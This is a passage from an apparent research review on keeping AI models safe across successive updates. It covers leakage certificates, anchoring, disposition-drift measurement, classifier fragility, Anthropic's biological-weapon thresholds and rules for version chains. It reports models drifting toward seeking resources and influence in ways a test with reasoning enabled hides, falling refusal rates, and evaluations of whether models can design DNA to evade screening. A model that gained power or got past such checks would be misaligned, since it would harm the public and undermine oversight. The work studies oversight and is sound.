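Part of the reason is that a slight shift in probabilities can reverse close decisions but not confident ones. If the old model's most probable option leads the next one by g in probability, the decision can change only if the KL divergence on that question is at least g²/2. Reversing a lead of 0.4 requires a divergence of at least 0.08, while for a lead of 0.1 the minimum is 0.005.

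The usual ways of making an update gentler don't target this quantity. Usama and Qadir tried lower learning rates, penalties on weight changes, mixing the old model's answers into the training data, and scaling down the finished update. At a quarter of its strength, the Qwen policy update leaked 4.4 percent instead of 21.8 percent, but the intended change, refiling articles, fell from 83 to 36 percentage points.

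Anchoring penalizes the divergence directly. Training minimizes

new-task loss + β · (average KL divergence from the old model on other questions)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This resembles learning without forgetting. The other questions need no labels, since the old model supplies the target. They do have to share the format of the questions that the developer wants to protect. Anchoring on ordinary chat text barely helped, whereas multiple-choice questions from unrelated datasets worked nearly as well as questions from the study's own pool.

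Without anchoring, no LoRA update qualified for even a 5 percent certificate. With anchoring, the medical, legal and policy updates all qualified on both main models after 200 to 1,750 samples, with β raised to 10 where 1 was too weak. Retrained versions also qualified on questions that Usama and Qadir had held back. On the 72-billion-parameter model, anchoring cut leakage from about 7 to below 3 percent for the medical update and from about 15 to below 2 percent for the policy update. It was less successful on Mistral-7B, where leakage on the policy update was still 4.2 percent at best and most orderings of the audit questions produced no certificate.

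Anchoring preserved large intended changes almost fully but could reduce small ones. On 6,277 medical questions, the ordinary update improved Qwen's accuracy by 2.8 points, and the anchored versions improved it by 1.5 to 2.2. Anchoring did not reduce Llama's gain, although that gain was only about 1 point. Anchoring also suppresses accidental improvements, such as the 1.1 points that Qwen had gained on other subjects.

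Anchoring can also make training slower. When Usama and Qadir trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, anchoring worked well only with a small learning rate and 64 extra questions at each step. Training then took 21 to 23 minutes instead of less than 3.

### Leakage over a chain of updates

Usama and Qadir prove that the leakages of successive updates add up to a limit on the whole chain. Let ℓt be the share of all traffic on which update t changes a decision outside its own declared region. Call an input's decision drifted if the latest version fT and the first version f0 decide differently on it and it lies outside every region declared so far. Then

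share of traffic that has drifted ≤ ℓ1 + ℓ2 + … + ℓT

If the last decision differs from the first, at least one update changed it. The input is outside every declared region, including that update's, so the change counted towards that update's leakage. The argument holds whether or not the updates affect the same inputs.

Each ℓt comes from a statistical test with its own chance of error. The test for update t has an error allowance of 5 percent × 6/(π²t²), which keeps the total below 5 percent for a chain of any length. The allowance is 3.0 percent for the first update, 0.76 percent for the second and 0.34 percent for the third.

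Usama and Qadir then applied the medical, legal, policy and fact-editing updates one after another, each starting from the previous model. The editing data now included 400 true facts, to stop the model from learning to avoid whatever answer it would otherwise have given. The table shows the drift after all four updates.

| Model | Drift, ordinary updates | Drift, anchored updates | Certified limit from adding the four leakages | Certified limit from comparing with f0 |
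|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 19.0% | 4.3% | 12.0% | 5.2% |
| Llama | 41.1% | 5.8% | 17.6% | 6.8% |

Both certified limits are for the anchored chain. When the updates were applied to Qwen in a different order, the ordinary chain's drift reached 56.3 percent, while the anchored chain's never exceeded 4.1 percent. But anchoring weakened the last step, the editing update, which raised the share of questions answered with the new facts by 32 points instead of 45 on Qwen, and by 52 instead of 60 on Llama. The researchers did not repeat the chains on the unused questions.

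The summed limit was more than twice the limit from comparing the last version with f0 directly. The sum counts a decision twice if two updates change it, even when the second restores the original answer. It also includes the statistical allowance from four tests instead of one.

This gets worse as the chain grows. If every update leaks a share ε of the traffic, the sum reaches 100 percent after 1/ε updates and no longer rules anything out. That takes 20 updates at 5 percent leakage, or 50 at 2 percent. Comparing directly with f0 avoids this accumulation, but the developer has to keep f0 and run it on current traffic.

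The limit also covers less of the traffic as developers declare more regions. In the experiment, the medical, legal, news and edited-fact questions made up about 41 percent of the traffic, so the drift figures cover only the other 59 percent. If the legal update damaged the model's medical answers, the damage would count as leakage for the legal update, but the limit on the whole chain would still exclude the medical questions.

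### Using the same audit data again

The guarantee for each update assumes that nobody used the audit questions to build or choose either of the two models being compared. Suppose a developer tests four candidates on the same questions and releases the one that leaks least. Part of its advantage may be luck on those questions. The next model starts from this one, so it also depends on the audit data, and the ordinary test on that data no longer has its stated chance of error.

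Using new traffic for every update avoids the problem. Otherwise, the developer can allow for every model that the earlier results might have led to. With four candidates per update, there are up to 4 comparisons at the first update, 16 at the second and 256 at the fourth. Dividing the fourth update's error allowance by 256 restores the guarantee. For an update with no leakage, this raises the minimum number of samples needed to certify 2 percent from about 310 to about 585. The number of extra samples is moderate at first but keeps rising with each update. The four-update experiment needed no such correction, because the researchers hadn't used the audit questions to train or choose any model in the chain.

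DISCERN likewise spreads a fixed error budget across an unlimited series of updates. With a budget of 5 percent, the chance that it ever gives a false verdict is at most 5 percent. Balachandran concludes that this rules out bio-creep "in the family-wise sense", meaning that no update with a loss above the stated tolerance passes. But bio-creep can occur without any false verdicts, because losses within the tolerance also add up across updates.

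### What a leakage certificate does not cover

A certificate limits how often decisions change, whether or not the changes are harmful. It also does not show whether the update did what its developer wanted inside the declared region. Three of the certificates on the unused questions were for medical updates whose benefit the researchers could not confirm.

Because leakage is an average, it can hide severe damage to a small group of inputs. After anchoring, the update that taught Qwen only false facts had a leakage of 5.3 percent. But closely related questions about other subjects made up 3.6 percent of the traffic, and the update changed 89 percent of the decisions on those. Usama and Qadir recommend a separate certificate for any group that matters. Like SimCert's guarantee, such a certificate still would not cover the worst input.

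As with top-1 equivalence, an option's lead can shrink almost to nothing without any leakage, and a very small shift in the next update could then reverse the decision.

The method works only for outputs that amount to a clear decision. When the models wrote out their answers to the multiple-choice questions, five of the six anchored updates still received a 5 percent certificate with the main test. To test open-ended chat, Usama and Qadir gave the models 2,000 real opening messages and had a larger model judge whether the replies differed in substance. Changing only the batch size altered 21 percent of Qwen's replies and 11 percent of Llama's, because a tiny numerical difference early in a long reply can change everything after it. Ordinary updates altered 40 to 51 percent of replies and anchored ones 23 to 40 percent. No update qualified for even a 10 percent certificate. Software that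 makes a model's output independent of the batch size might remove much of the noise.

### Measuring a change in disposition

A developer may care more about whether a model has become more willing to do harm than about how many of its replies have changed. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) presents a way to measure changes in a model's disposition, meaning its stable tendency to behave in certain ways, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. To measure whether a model tries to gain unnecessary resources or influence, Kaplan wrote 30 questions. Another model rephrased each question, giving six versions, and labelled the replies.

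Kaplan first measured how much the scores varied when nothing had changed. Each model answered everything twice, and its two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Kaplan then fine-tuned models on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that was subtly harmful. The table shows the change in Qwen3.5-9B's share of acceptable replies about resources and influence, relative to the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

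| Harmful share of training data | With reasoning on | With reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

Training on data that was three-quarters harmful had no detectable effect when the model could reason before answering. Switching off reasoning, without changing the weights, revealed a 30-point fall. Readings of the model's internal activity also shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. A series of versions could therefore keep passing a test with reasoning on while the underlying disposition got worse, and an operator who later turned reasoning off to save money would be the first to see it. The evidence comes from one small reasoning model and deliberately harmful training, so it doesn't show how common this is in ordinary updates.

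Kaplan also reports the smallest change that each comparison would detect 80 percent of the time. It was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on and 8 with reasoning off, and halving it takes four times as many questions. If each update lowered the score by 2 points, comparisons with the previous version would usually miss the drop, but after five updates a comparison with the first version would probably detect the 10-point fall. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes a drift statistic that compares only consecutive versions, so it could miss such a decline, though the paper also recommends running a fixed set of tests after every update.

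### Safety classifiers that depend on the old model

An update can also disable a safety tool that hasn't itself changed. Some developers detect toxic text with a small classifier trained on the embeddings from one version of a language model. If an update changes the embeddings, the classifier may no longer recognize toxic text.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained such classifiers on 10,000 online comments, then added increasing amounts of noise to the embeddings to imitate updates. Noise of about 0.02 to 0.03 reduced the classifiers' AUC from 0.85 to 0.90 down to about 0.5, no better than guessing. Their average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72 percent of the errors had confidence above 0.8. A developer who monitored confidence alone might not notice that the classifier had stopped working.

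Sahoo and colleagues describe a noise level of 0.02 as a rotation of about 1 degree, but the rotation was probably much larger. Their formula adds independent noise of that size to each of 896 coordinates, which rotates an embedding by about 31 degrees. They also didn't test any real model updates, which may change embeddings in a more orderly way. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier can fail while remaining confident, but not how small an update could cause this.

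The same dependence limits the certified boxes that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues computed for hate-speech classifiers. Those certificates cover changes to the classifier's own weights and assume that the embeddings stay fixed. If the developer replaces the language model that produces the embeddings, the certificate no longer applies, even if the classifier's weights are still inside the box. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier after every update to the language model and testing it on newly labelled examples.

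## Frontier model releases judged against fixed risk thresholds

Leakage tests compare two versions of a model on questions with clear answers. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, also worry about harms that no single answer reveals. Planning a biological weapon with a model's help might take weeks of conversation, most of it about ordinary science. Nobody has formally verified a frontier model against such a harm. Developers instead write down thresholds for dangerous abilities and judge each release against them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes enough about these judgements for readers to follow one threshold through several releases in 2026.

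### Why frontier models have no proofs

The largest network in the 2026 verification competition is a convolutional image classifier. Language models are transformers, which are harder to bound than layers with fixed weights because they multiply together quantities that all depend on the input. The networks in the competition's vision-transformer benchmark have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Another benchmark uses image generators with transformer layers and up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers vary. The sentence-classification network has about 4,000 parameters and takes 30 numbers as input. Frontier models are far larger and can take whole books as input.

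Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem, but progress could be quick. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the verifier that came second, in two months with Anthropic's coding agent.

Even a much faster verifier would need a precise condition to prove about the model's outputs, but Anthropic's thresholds concern what people could accomplish with a model, which depends on their skills, their equipment and how well they use the model. A world model like the one Dalrymple and colleagues propose could in principle connect a model's replies to such outcomes, but it would have to predict the course of biological research.

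### Thresholds that a model may cross

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon. CB-2 concerns new types of weapon.

A model that crosses one of these thresholds may still be released if Anthropic judges that the safeguards keep the risk low, so a threshold works differently from the speed controller's limit of 100. Developers want their models to get better at biology, so getting closer to CB-2 is partly a sign of success. The unwanted change would be for safeguards to weaken, or to stay the same while the abilities they guard against grow.

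A model and its safeguards can vary independently. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos.

### What triggers a reassessment

With each major release, Anthropic publishes a system card describing the model's abilities and safeguards. It also publishes risk reports that cover all its models together. These come out every three to six months, according to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, a news summary of the policy.

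Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to publish a discussion when a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last risk report, explaining how the model changes that report's analysis. Anthropic quoted this rule in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview and applied it because the model was much more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly more capable", so deciding whether a release qualifies takes judgement. Anthropic refined its approach to these updates in May, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

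Anthropic may skip its most laborious studies, such as trials of how much a model helps volunteers, when a model does not advance the frontier. It explains in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the results would be unlikely to change the conclusion.

The reference version is usually the most capable earlier model. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reported that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model. For one threshold, on automated research, Anthropic therefore relied on what it calls a bound inherited from a more capable model. If Mythos Preview is below a threshold and Opus 4.8 is no more capable, Opus 4.8 is below it too. This reasoning can cover any number of releases without letting small capability gains accumulate, because the reference doesn't change until a model exceeds it.

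It does require that the models rank in the same order on the ability in question, and a model that is behind overall can still be ahead in one part of biology. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. But when Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on designing RNA sequences six weeks later, it named Opus 5 as the previous best model.

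Small gains are harder to deal with than models that stay behind the frontier. Anthropic found "modest capability gains" in biology from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. In November, commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) described the latest biology results as "a modest improvement all around". Anthropic's biology section for Mythos 5.1 compares the model with its recent predecessors but does not add up the change since an earlier model.

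Two features of the process limit this problem. Anthropic judges each frontier model against the threshold itself as well as against its predecessors, and successive system cards refer to the same risk report. The August 2026 report, which covers models as of July 15, was the reference for both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A new report becomes the new reference, much as a medical device manufacturer can base a new change plan on an updated device.

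In April, Anthropic measured how much Mythos Preview helped people relative to the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. This comparison captures gains that accumulate across releases, each of which might look like a small step when compared only with the previous model.

### One threshold through five releases

The table follows CB-2 from April to November 2026. Anthropic concluded every time that the model had not crossed it.

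| Release | Month | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Limited by weak open-ended reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting of hypotheses |
| Mythos 5 | June | A "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | Modest gains, with the main weaknesses remaining |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Modestly different from Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses |
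| Mythos 5.2 | November | Still poor at judging which ideas are new |

These five verdicts do not all refer to the same specification. In April, a model would cross CB-2 if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help because they made these actors more productive in general. It argued that this reading did not match the risk it was worried about, and said it would probably revise the wording.

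Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold on May 26, in version 3.3 of the policy, saying the change better tracked "the threat model of concern." A model now crosses CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing new weapons. The test is whether a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic used the new wording for Mythos 5 in June.

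The new threshold is harder to cross in that a model must substitute for an expert rather than just help one, but easier in that it requires only the potential for catastrophic harm and no longer mentions damage far beyond COVID-19. The effect on Mythos 5 is difficult to judge. Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing new biological weapons and materially improve their chances, which sounds a lot like significant help. But in April Anthropic had already interpreted the old wording as something like continuous access to a world-leading expert, so the revision mostly brought the text into line with the standard its staff were applying.

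The cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 use almost identical wording, and Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 by the same idea, whether the model could substitute for scarce expertise. Those three verdicts can reasonably count as checks against an unchanged threshold. Including the April verdict would require an argument about what the earlier wording meant.

### Test scores that do not form a series

The tests also changed while the threshold stayed the same. Most of the automated tests with published pass marks concern CB-1, which Anthropic already treats these models as having reached, but they still show how hard it is to track a dangerous ability from one release to the next.

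| Test | Mark for notable ability | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology planning, task 1 | above 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Virology questions with images, old version | 0.221 | 0.57 | 0.56 | not reported |
| Virology questions with images, new version | 0.221 | not reported | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On the planning task, Mythos 5 scored below a threshold that its weaker predecessor had passed. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers, which often left out small steps that earn points, and did not think the model was less capable. Someone judging risk by the score alone would have concluded that Mythos 5 was less dangerous than its predecessor.

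On the questions with images, the expert average is 0.221, and all the models in the table score more than twice that, so passing the mark no longer distinguishes them. Anthropic also updated the software that runs this test. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 in the old version, and they scored 0.55 and 0.59 in the new one. The models had not changed, but the update reversed their order and shifted their scores by about as much as successive releases differ. Anthropic did not consider the differences meaningful.

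A third test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening used by DNA synthesis companies. In June, a model reached the "high concern" level if it evaded all the screening methods for at least one of ten pathogens. In September, it had to meet every criterion for all ten pathogens on all methods. As written, the September level is much harder to reach, but the June wording may have been a mistake, because it allowed a model to reach high concern without reaching low concern. Neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 reached the low level. Anthropic plans to retire the test because it doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work.

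Anthropic was more careful when it began reporting two new measures for the RNA design task. It added them because they separated recent models better, but it kept applying the pass marks to the original measures, so the old series continues.

The most important evidence for CB-2 comes from human-run evaluations, a dependence that *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out. In one exercise, PhD biologists worked with language-model specialists for 16 hours on protecting a crop from an engineered disease. If teams without specialist knowledge do as well as teams with it, the model may be supplying the missing expertise.

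With Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which Anthropic called its strongest single sign of CB-2 ability. With Mythos 5.1, a slightly more capable model, the specialist teams scored marginally higher, though the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The first test had six teams and the second had five, so one unusually good or bad team could account for the difference.

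By November the exercise had new scenarios, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The estimate for Mythos 5 on the crop problem had averaged 72.5 days. Because the tasks were different, the fall from 72.5 to 8.4 days and the partial recovery to 15 may not reflect changes in the models' ability.

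### Verdicts without distances

CB-2 has no numeric threshold, so we can't report a margin. The closest substitute is a scale from 0 to 4 on which experts rate how much the model helped them, with 4 for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Among the three chemistry experts, two rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it 0. A half-point shift between releases would be hard to detect with so few raters who disagree so much.

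Anthropic also lists the weaknesses that it says keep a model below the CB-2 threshold. The list changes as models improve, so readers can't use the number of weaknesses left as a rough measure of a model's distance from the threshold. In June, red-teamers (experts who probe a model for dangerous abilities) found that Mythos 5 invented citations. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 almost never did, but that it sometimes misrepresented what real papers had found. Anthropic then added this weakness to the list. It may well be a serious obstacle to dangerous research, but because it was added after the test, readers can't tell from the list alone whether the model has moved closer to the threshold.

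Anthropic relies on judgement partly for practical reasons. It noted in April that Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of its most concrete tests. The remaining evidence, such as trends across models and reports from staff who used them, was harder to interpret. Anthropic also argues that risks change as models become more capable and people use them in new settings, so its assessments have to change too. A fixed set of tests would make results easier to compare across models, but it would soon stop measuring anything of interest.

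Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, but asked what higher number would have changed the verdict. Mowshowitz's larger objection was that each release brings modest gains until one day people notice a step change, and he was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

Part of this objection applies even if no new version appears. Mowshowitz expects someone to find a way around the models' failures, and better techniques for using an existing model could do that without any change to its weights. Anthropic found that better prompting and supporting software partly corrected Mythos 5.1's weaknesses, although gaps in ideas and knowledge remained after persistent effort. It also found that even experienced researchers struggle to get the most out of a model. A verdict reached before release therefore depends on how skilfully the testers used the model,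 and users have much longer to improve their technique. Risk reports can reconsider older models, but only when the next report is due.

Disagreement is easier to see when a threshold includes a number. One reason Anthropic gave for keeping Mythos 5.1 below its threshold for automated research was that it had not observed AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI progress. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 was still below the threshold. In November, he cited an estimate by METR, a research group that tests AI models, that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. Both sides can argue about how to measure the factor, but 1.9 is close to the doubling in the threshold.

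Outside testing does not necessarily settle whether a model meets a fixed risk threshold. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and tested it on five tasks. It studied the model's effect on AI research but did not set out to verify compliance with any Anthropic threshold.

### Stronger safeguards, growing risk

Anthropic strengthened its biology safeguards without waiting for a model to cross CB-2. When the verdict on Mythos 5 became uncertain in June, it added classifiers to Fable 5 that restrict access to frontier biology research. It applied the same expanded safeguards to Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, whereas Opus 5 had been released with lighter ones. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that decisions like these are made in a grey area below the threshold, and proposes defining warning levels there in advance, based on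 which obstacles to making a weapon a model has removed.

Unchanged safeguards can become less adequate when the model they protect becomes more dangerous. Anthropic kept its existing security controls for Mythos 5, but thought that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining the unprotected model, for example by stealing its weights. A few months earlier, the same theft would have yielded a less dangerous model. Anthropic's overall risk ratings partly reflect this change. For CB-1, it rated the catastrophic risk after safeguards as "very low but not negligible" in April and "low but still not negligible" in June. The ratings have no published numerical boundaries, but they show a change that the unchanged CB-2 verdicts do not.

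A model's own refusals are another safeguard, and the results for these were mixed. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in ones about surveillance and influence operations. On single requests, its rate of harmless responses was slightly lower, mainly because of questions about illegal substances. In tests as an agent, without the extra protections used in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested.

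Greater scientific ability does not require any of these declines, so a developer would want to keep them from accumulating. Most of the comparisons are with Opus 5, the previous model in the same line. If each model refused slightly fewer harmful requests than the last, every system card could truthfully call the difference small even as the total decline grew.

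## Which cross-version properties would catch the movement

When refusals decline slowly, every version can pass a comparison with the previous one, and can pass a fixed minimum until the allowance is gone. A cross-version property, which is a requirement on two or more versions together, can stop the decline earlier. Regulators, auditors and verification researchers have each used different properties. The speed controller, whose margin falls by 2 with each update, from 20 to 0, is a common test for them.

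### Seven rules on the controller chain

Let m(t) be the margin of version t, and let D(s, t) be the largest change in C·f(x) between versions s and t on any input in X. For the controller, D(s, t) is the difference in top speed.

| Rule | Version t passes if | Setting | Last version to pass | Margin guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed floor | m(t) ≥ 0 | none | 10 | 0 |
| Floor with a reserve | m(t) ≥ r | r = 5 | 7 | 5 |
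| Limit on change from the previous version | D(t − 1, t) ≤ s | s = 3 | no stop; version 11 passes | none |
| Limit on change from the first version | D(0, t) ≤ c | c = 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Limit on loss from the best margin so far | m(t) ≥ best earlier margin − d | d = 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Budget on total change | D(0, 1) + … + D(t − 1, t) ≤ B | B = 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Alarm on a run of declines | the last k updates did not all lower m | k = 4 | 3; the alarm sounds at version 4 | none |

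The stopping points depend on the settings, which are arbitrary. If d were 15 instead of 4, the best-margin rule would stop the chain after version 7, as the reserve does.

The limit on change from the previous version fails at any setting of 2 or more, because the permitted changes add up. Adding a fixed floor would exclude version 11, but the chain would still reach a margin of zero.

Scrivens tested a version of this rule in which the permitted step shrinks with the margin. The procedure, called ball chaining, divides the current model's margin by 2.5 times an estimate of how strongly behaviour responds to parameter changes. Any new model within the resulting radius of the current one passes. The procedure then verifies the best of these models, measures its margin and computes a new radius. For the speed controller, the first radius would be 20/2.5 = 8. If an optimizer used the full radius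 each time, the margin would fall to 12, 7.2, 4.3 and so on, reaching about 0.12 after ten rounds and continuing to shrink without ever reaching zero.

In Scrivens's largest test, on a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, the model moved 234 times the first radius over 42 such rounds. The safety test detected no violations among the accepted models, although the sensitivity to parameter changes was an estimate, not a proven bound. The experiment was meant to show that a model can keep improving under this kind of gate, but it also shows that a limit on each step does little to restrict total movement.

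A reserve has a related weakness, because requiring a margin of 5 is the same as lowering the speed limit from 100 to 95, and developers who want speed will then approach 95. In the HASARD benchmark, the safety cost of trained policies followed the limit wherever the researchers set it. A reserve still protects against a written limit that is slightly too high.

### What the stricter rules give up

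If the limit of 100 is correct, every early stop gives up some speed. The fixed floor allows a controller 25 percent faster than version 0. The reserve allows 17.5 percent, the limit on change from the first version allows 12.5 percent, and the limit on loss from the best margin allows only 5 percent.

An old reference version can also be a bad one. Suppose version 0 had a top speed of 98. A permitted change of 10 would then allow 108, which breaks the specification, and would block a repair that lowered the top speed to 85. Adding the fixed floor solves the first problem. A one-sided limit solves the second:

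C·ft(x) ≥ C·f0(x) − c for every x in X

This restricts losses of margin on each input and leaves the developers free to make the controller safer.

Even then, comparing each version with the first protects only the margin the first version had. If updates lower the top speed from 80 to 70 and later ones raise it to 90, the margin rises to 30 and then falls to 10, but no version differs from the first by more than 10. The Baseline policy in the medical simulations failed in the same way once the software had improved. The limit on loss from the best margin would stop the top speed from rising above 74.

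That rule has the opposite problem, because one very cautious version can block later ones. If a single update lowers the top speed to 60, the best margin becomes 40, and no later version faster than 64 can pass. Even version 0 would fail. Someone would have to use more than the margin to decide whether the slow version was an improvement worth protecting or a mistake.

### A chain that goes back and forth

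Suppose the controller's top speed alternates between 80 and 82 from one version to the next, so its margin below the limit alternates between 20 and 18. Six of the seven rules accept every version. The budget on total change rejects version 6, even though it is identical to version 0, because six changes of 2 add up to 12.

Real updates probably cause some of this overcounting. Usama and Qadir found that different updates tend to change the same close decisions. When they trained a model on medical or legal questions, 74 to 85 percent of the decisions that changed outside the declared region also changed in at least two other models. Their limit on lifetime drift is a sum of leakages, so it can count such decisions more than once.

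Unlike a comparison with f0, a budget allows the developer to delete old models, which could matter to a company that can't keep them all running. Each entry in the sum compares two neighbouring versions, and by the triangle inequality the total also limits the change since the first version.

Going back and forth can also defeat the alarm. Suppose three updates each lower the margin by 3 and a fourth raises it by 1, and the pattern then repeats:

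20, 17, 14, 11, 12, 9, 6, 3, 4, 1, −2

Version 10 breaks the specification, but the margin never falls four times in a row, so the alarm doesn't go off. No step is larger than 3, so the limit on change from the previous version doesn't catch the violation either.

The alarm can also sound by chance. If each update is equally likely to raise or lower the margin, four declines in a row will occur after 30 updates on average. That may be acceptable, since an alarm only prompts a review and doesn't block an update. On the original chain, it sounds while the margin is still 12.

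### A chain whose worst case stays the same

The margin measures only the worst input, so a chain of versions can move toward the limit on many other inputs without changing the margin. Suppose a built-in limiter caps the controller's speed at 95. Version 0 reaches 95 only when the driver presses the pedal all the way. Each update makes the pedal more sensitive, reducing the press needed to reach 95 by 2 percent of the pedal's range.

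| Version | Pedal position at which the speed reaches 95 | Margin | Share of pedal positions with a speed above 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 5 | 24% |

The four rules that use only the margin (the floor, the reserve, the limit on loss from the best margin, and the alarm) accept all these versions. The chain still becomes more dangerous if the written limit is wrong. If the highest safe speed is really 94, version 0 is too fast at 1 percent of pedal positions and version 10 at 21 percent.

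Comparing outputs input by input reveals the movement. At the pedal position where version t first reaches 95, it is 1.9t faster than version 0. This difference is 9.5 at version 5 and 11.4 at version 6, so the limit on change from the first version stops the chain after version 5, as does the budget on total change. The limit on change from the previous version doesn't stop it, because each step is between 1.9 and 2.3.

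Of the seven rules, only the limit on change from the first version stops both this chain and the original one while accepting the chain that alternates between 80 and 82. Its one-sided form does the same. This is a good reason to keep f0, as long as a fixed floor and an occasional review of the reference make up for the rule's weaknesses.

A developer could also limit the share of inputs that come close to the limit:

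q(t) = share of inputs with C·ft(x) < 10, with the requirement q(t) ≤ q(0) + a

A random sample of 1,000 inputs would estimate the shares in the table to within about 3 percentage points. The result depends on which inputs people use, so it is normally an estimate rather than a proof.

Measurements on language models suggest that this share is worth tracking, because updates mostly reverse close decisions. In Usama and Qadir's experiments, medical and legal updates changed 50 to 60 percent of the nearly tied decisions outside the declared region, but at most 0.4 percent of those with the largest leads.

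The limiter also hides how fast the controller would go without it. At full pedal, version 3 would reach a speed of 101 and version 10 would reach 119. Anyone who removed the limiter because ten versions had kept a margin of 5 would release a controller that breaks the specification. *Who Improves the Robot?* recommends that developers log the actions a robot's policy proposes separately from those the robot carries out, because frequent corrections by a safety filter can conceal an unsafe policy.

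### What each rule requires a developer to measure

| Rule | Measurement | Can a verifier prove it? | Tests on a chain of versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed floor | Sign of the new margin | Yes, for small networks | Cheng and Yan's four fine-tuned versions |
| Floor with a reserve | Whether the margin is at least r | Yes, by changing one constant | None |
| Limit on change from the previous version | Difference between neighbours | Yes, most easily for small updates | Scrivens's ball chaining; the Reset simulations |
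| Limit on change from the first version | Difference from f0 | Yes, but it gets harder as versions diverge | Usama and Qadir's four updates; the Baseline simulations |
| Limit on loss from the best margin | Margins bounded from both sides | Yes, if the bounds are tight | The BAC simulations, with accuracy instead of a margin |
| Budget on total change | Every difference between neighbours | Yes, but looseness adds up | Usama and Qadir's four updates |
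| Alarm on a run of declines | Margins with errors smaller than the declines | Only when successive ranges don't overlap | None |

Most of these tests used a quantity related to the margin, such as accuracy or the share of changed decisions. Ball chaining comes closest to a rule on the margin itself, because each measured margin determines the next permitted step.

Proving that a new version satisfies the rule about the best margin requires an upper bound on the best earlier margin and a lower bound on the new one. Suppose the best earlier margin lies between 18 and 21 and the permitted loss is 4. The new version must then have a proven margin of at least 21 − 4 = 17. Using the old lower bound would allow a margin of 14, which could be a loss of 7. A loose upper bound makes the rule stricter than the developer intended.

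Measurement error has a similar effect when margins are estimated. If ten versions have the same true margin and each measurement has a typical error of 2, the highest reading will be about 3 above the true margin on average. A permitted loss of 4 from that reading then leaves room for a real loss of only about 1. Choosing the candidate with the highest measured margin produces the same bias. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls for evaluating each successor independently of the scores that developers used to select it. Measuring a version again before it becomes the record would do this.

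Statistical errors also make long chains of updates hard to protect. In the companion paper on the limits of safety gates, Scrivens considers a gate that may accept at most one unsafe update, on average, in a million attempts. When safe and unsafe updates look fairly similar (two bell curves one standard deviation apart), even the best error-prone gate can accept only about 87 good updates. A sound verifier that can prove half of the good updates safe would accept about 500,000. Developers of large language models mostly have only tests, so a strict lifetime limit on errors could nearly halt their updates.

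### Choosing the metric

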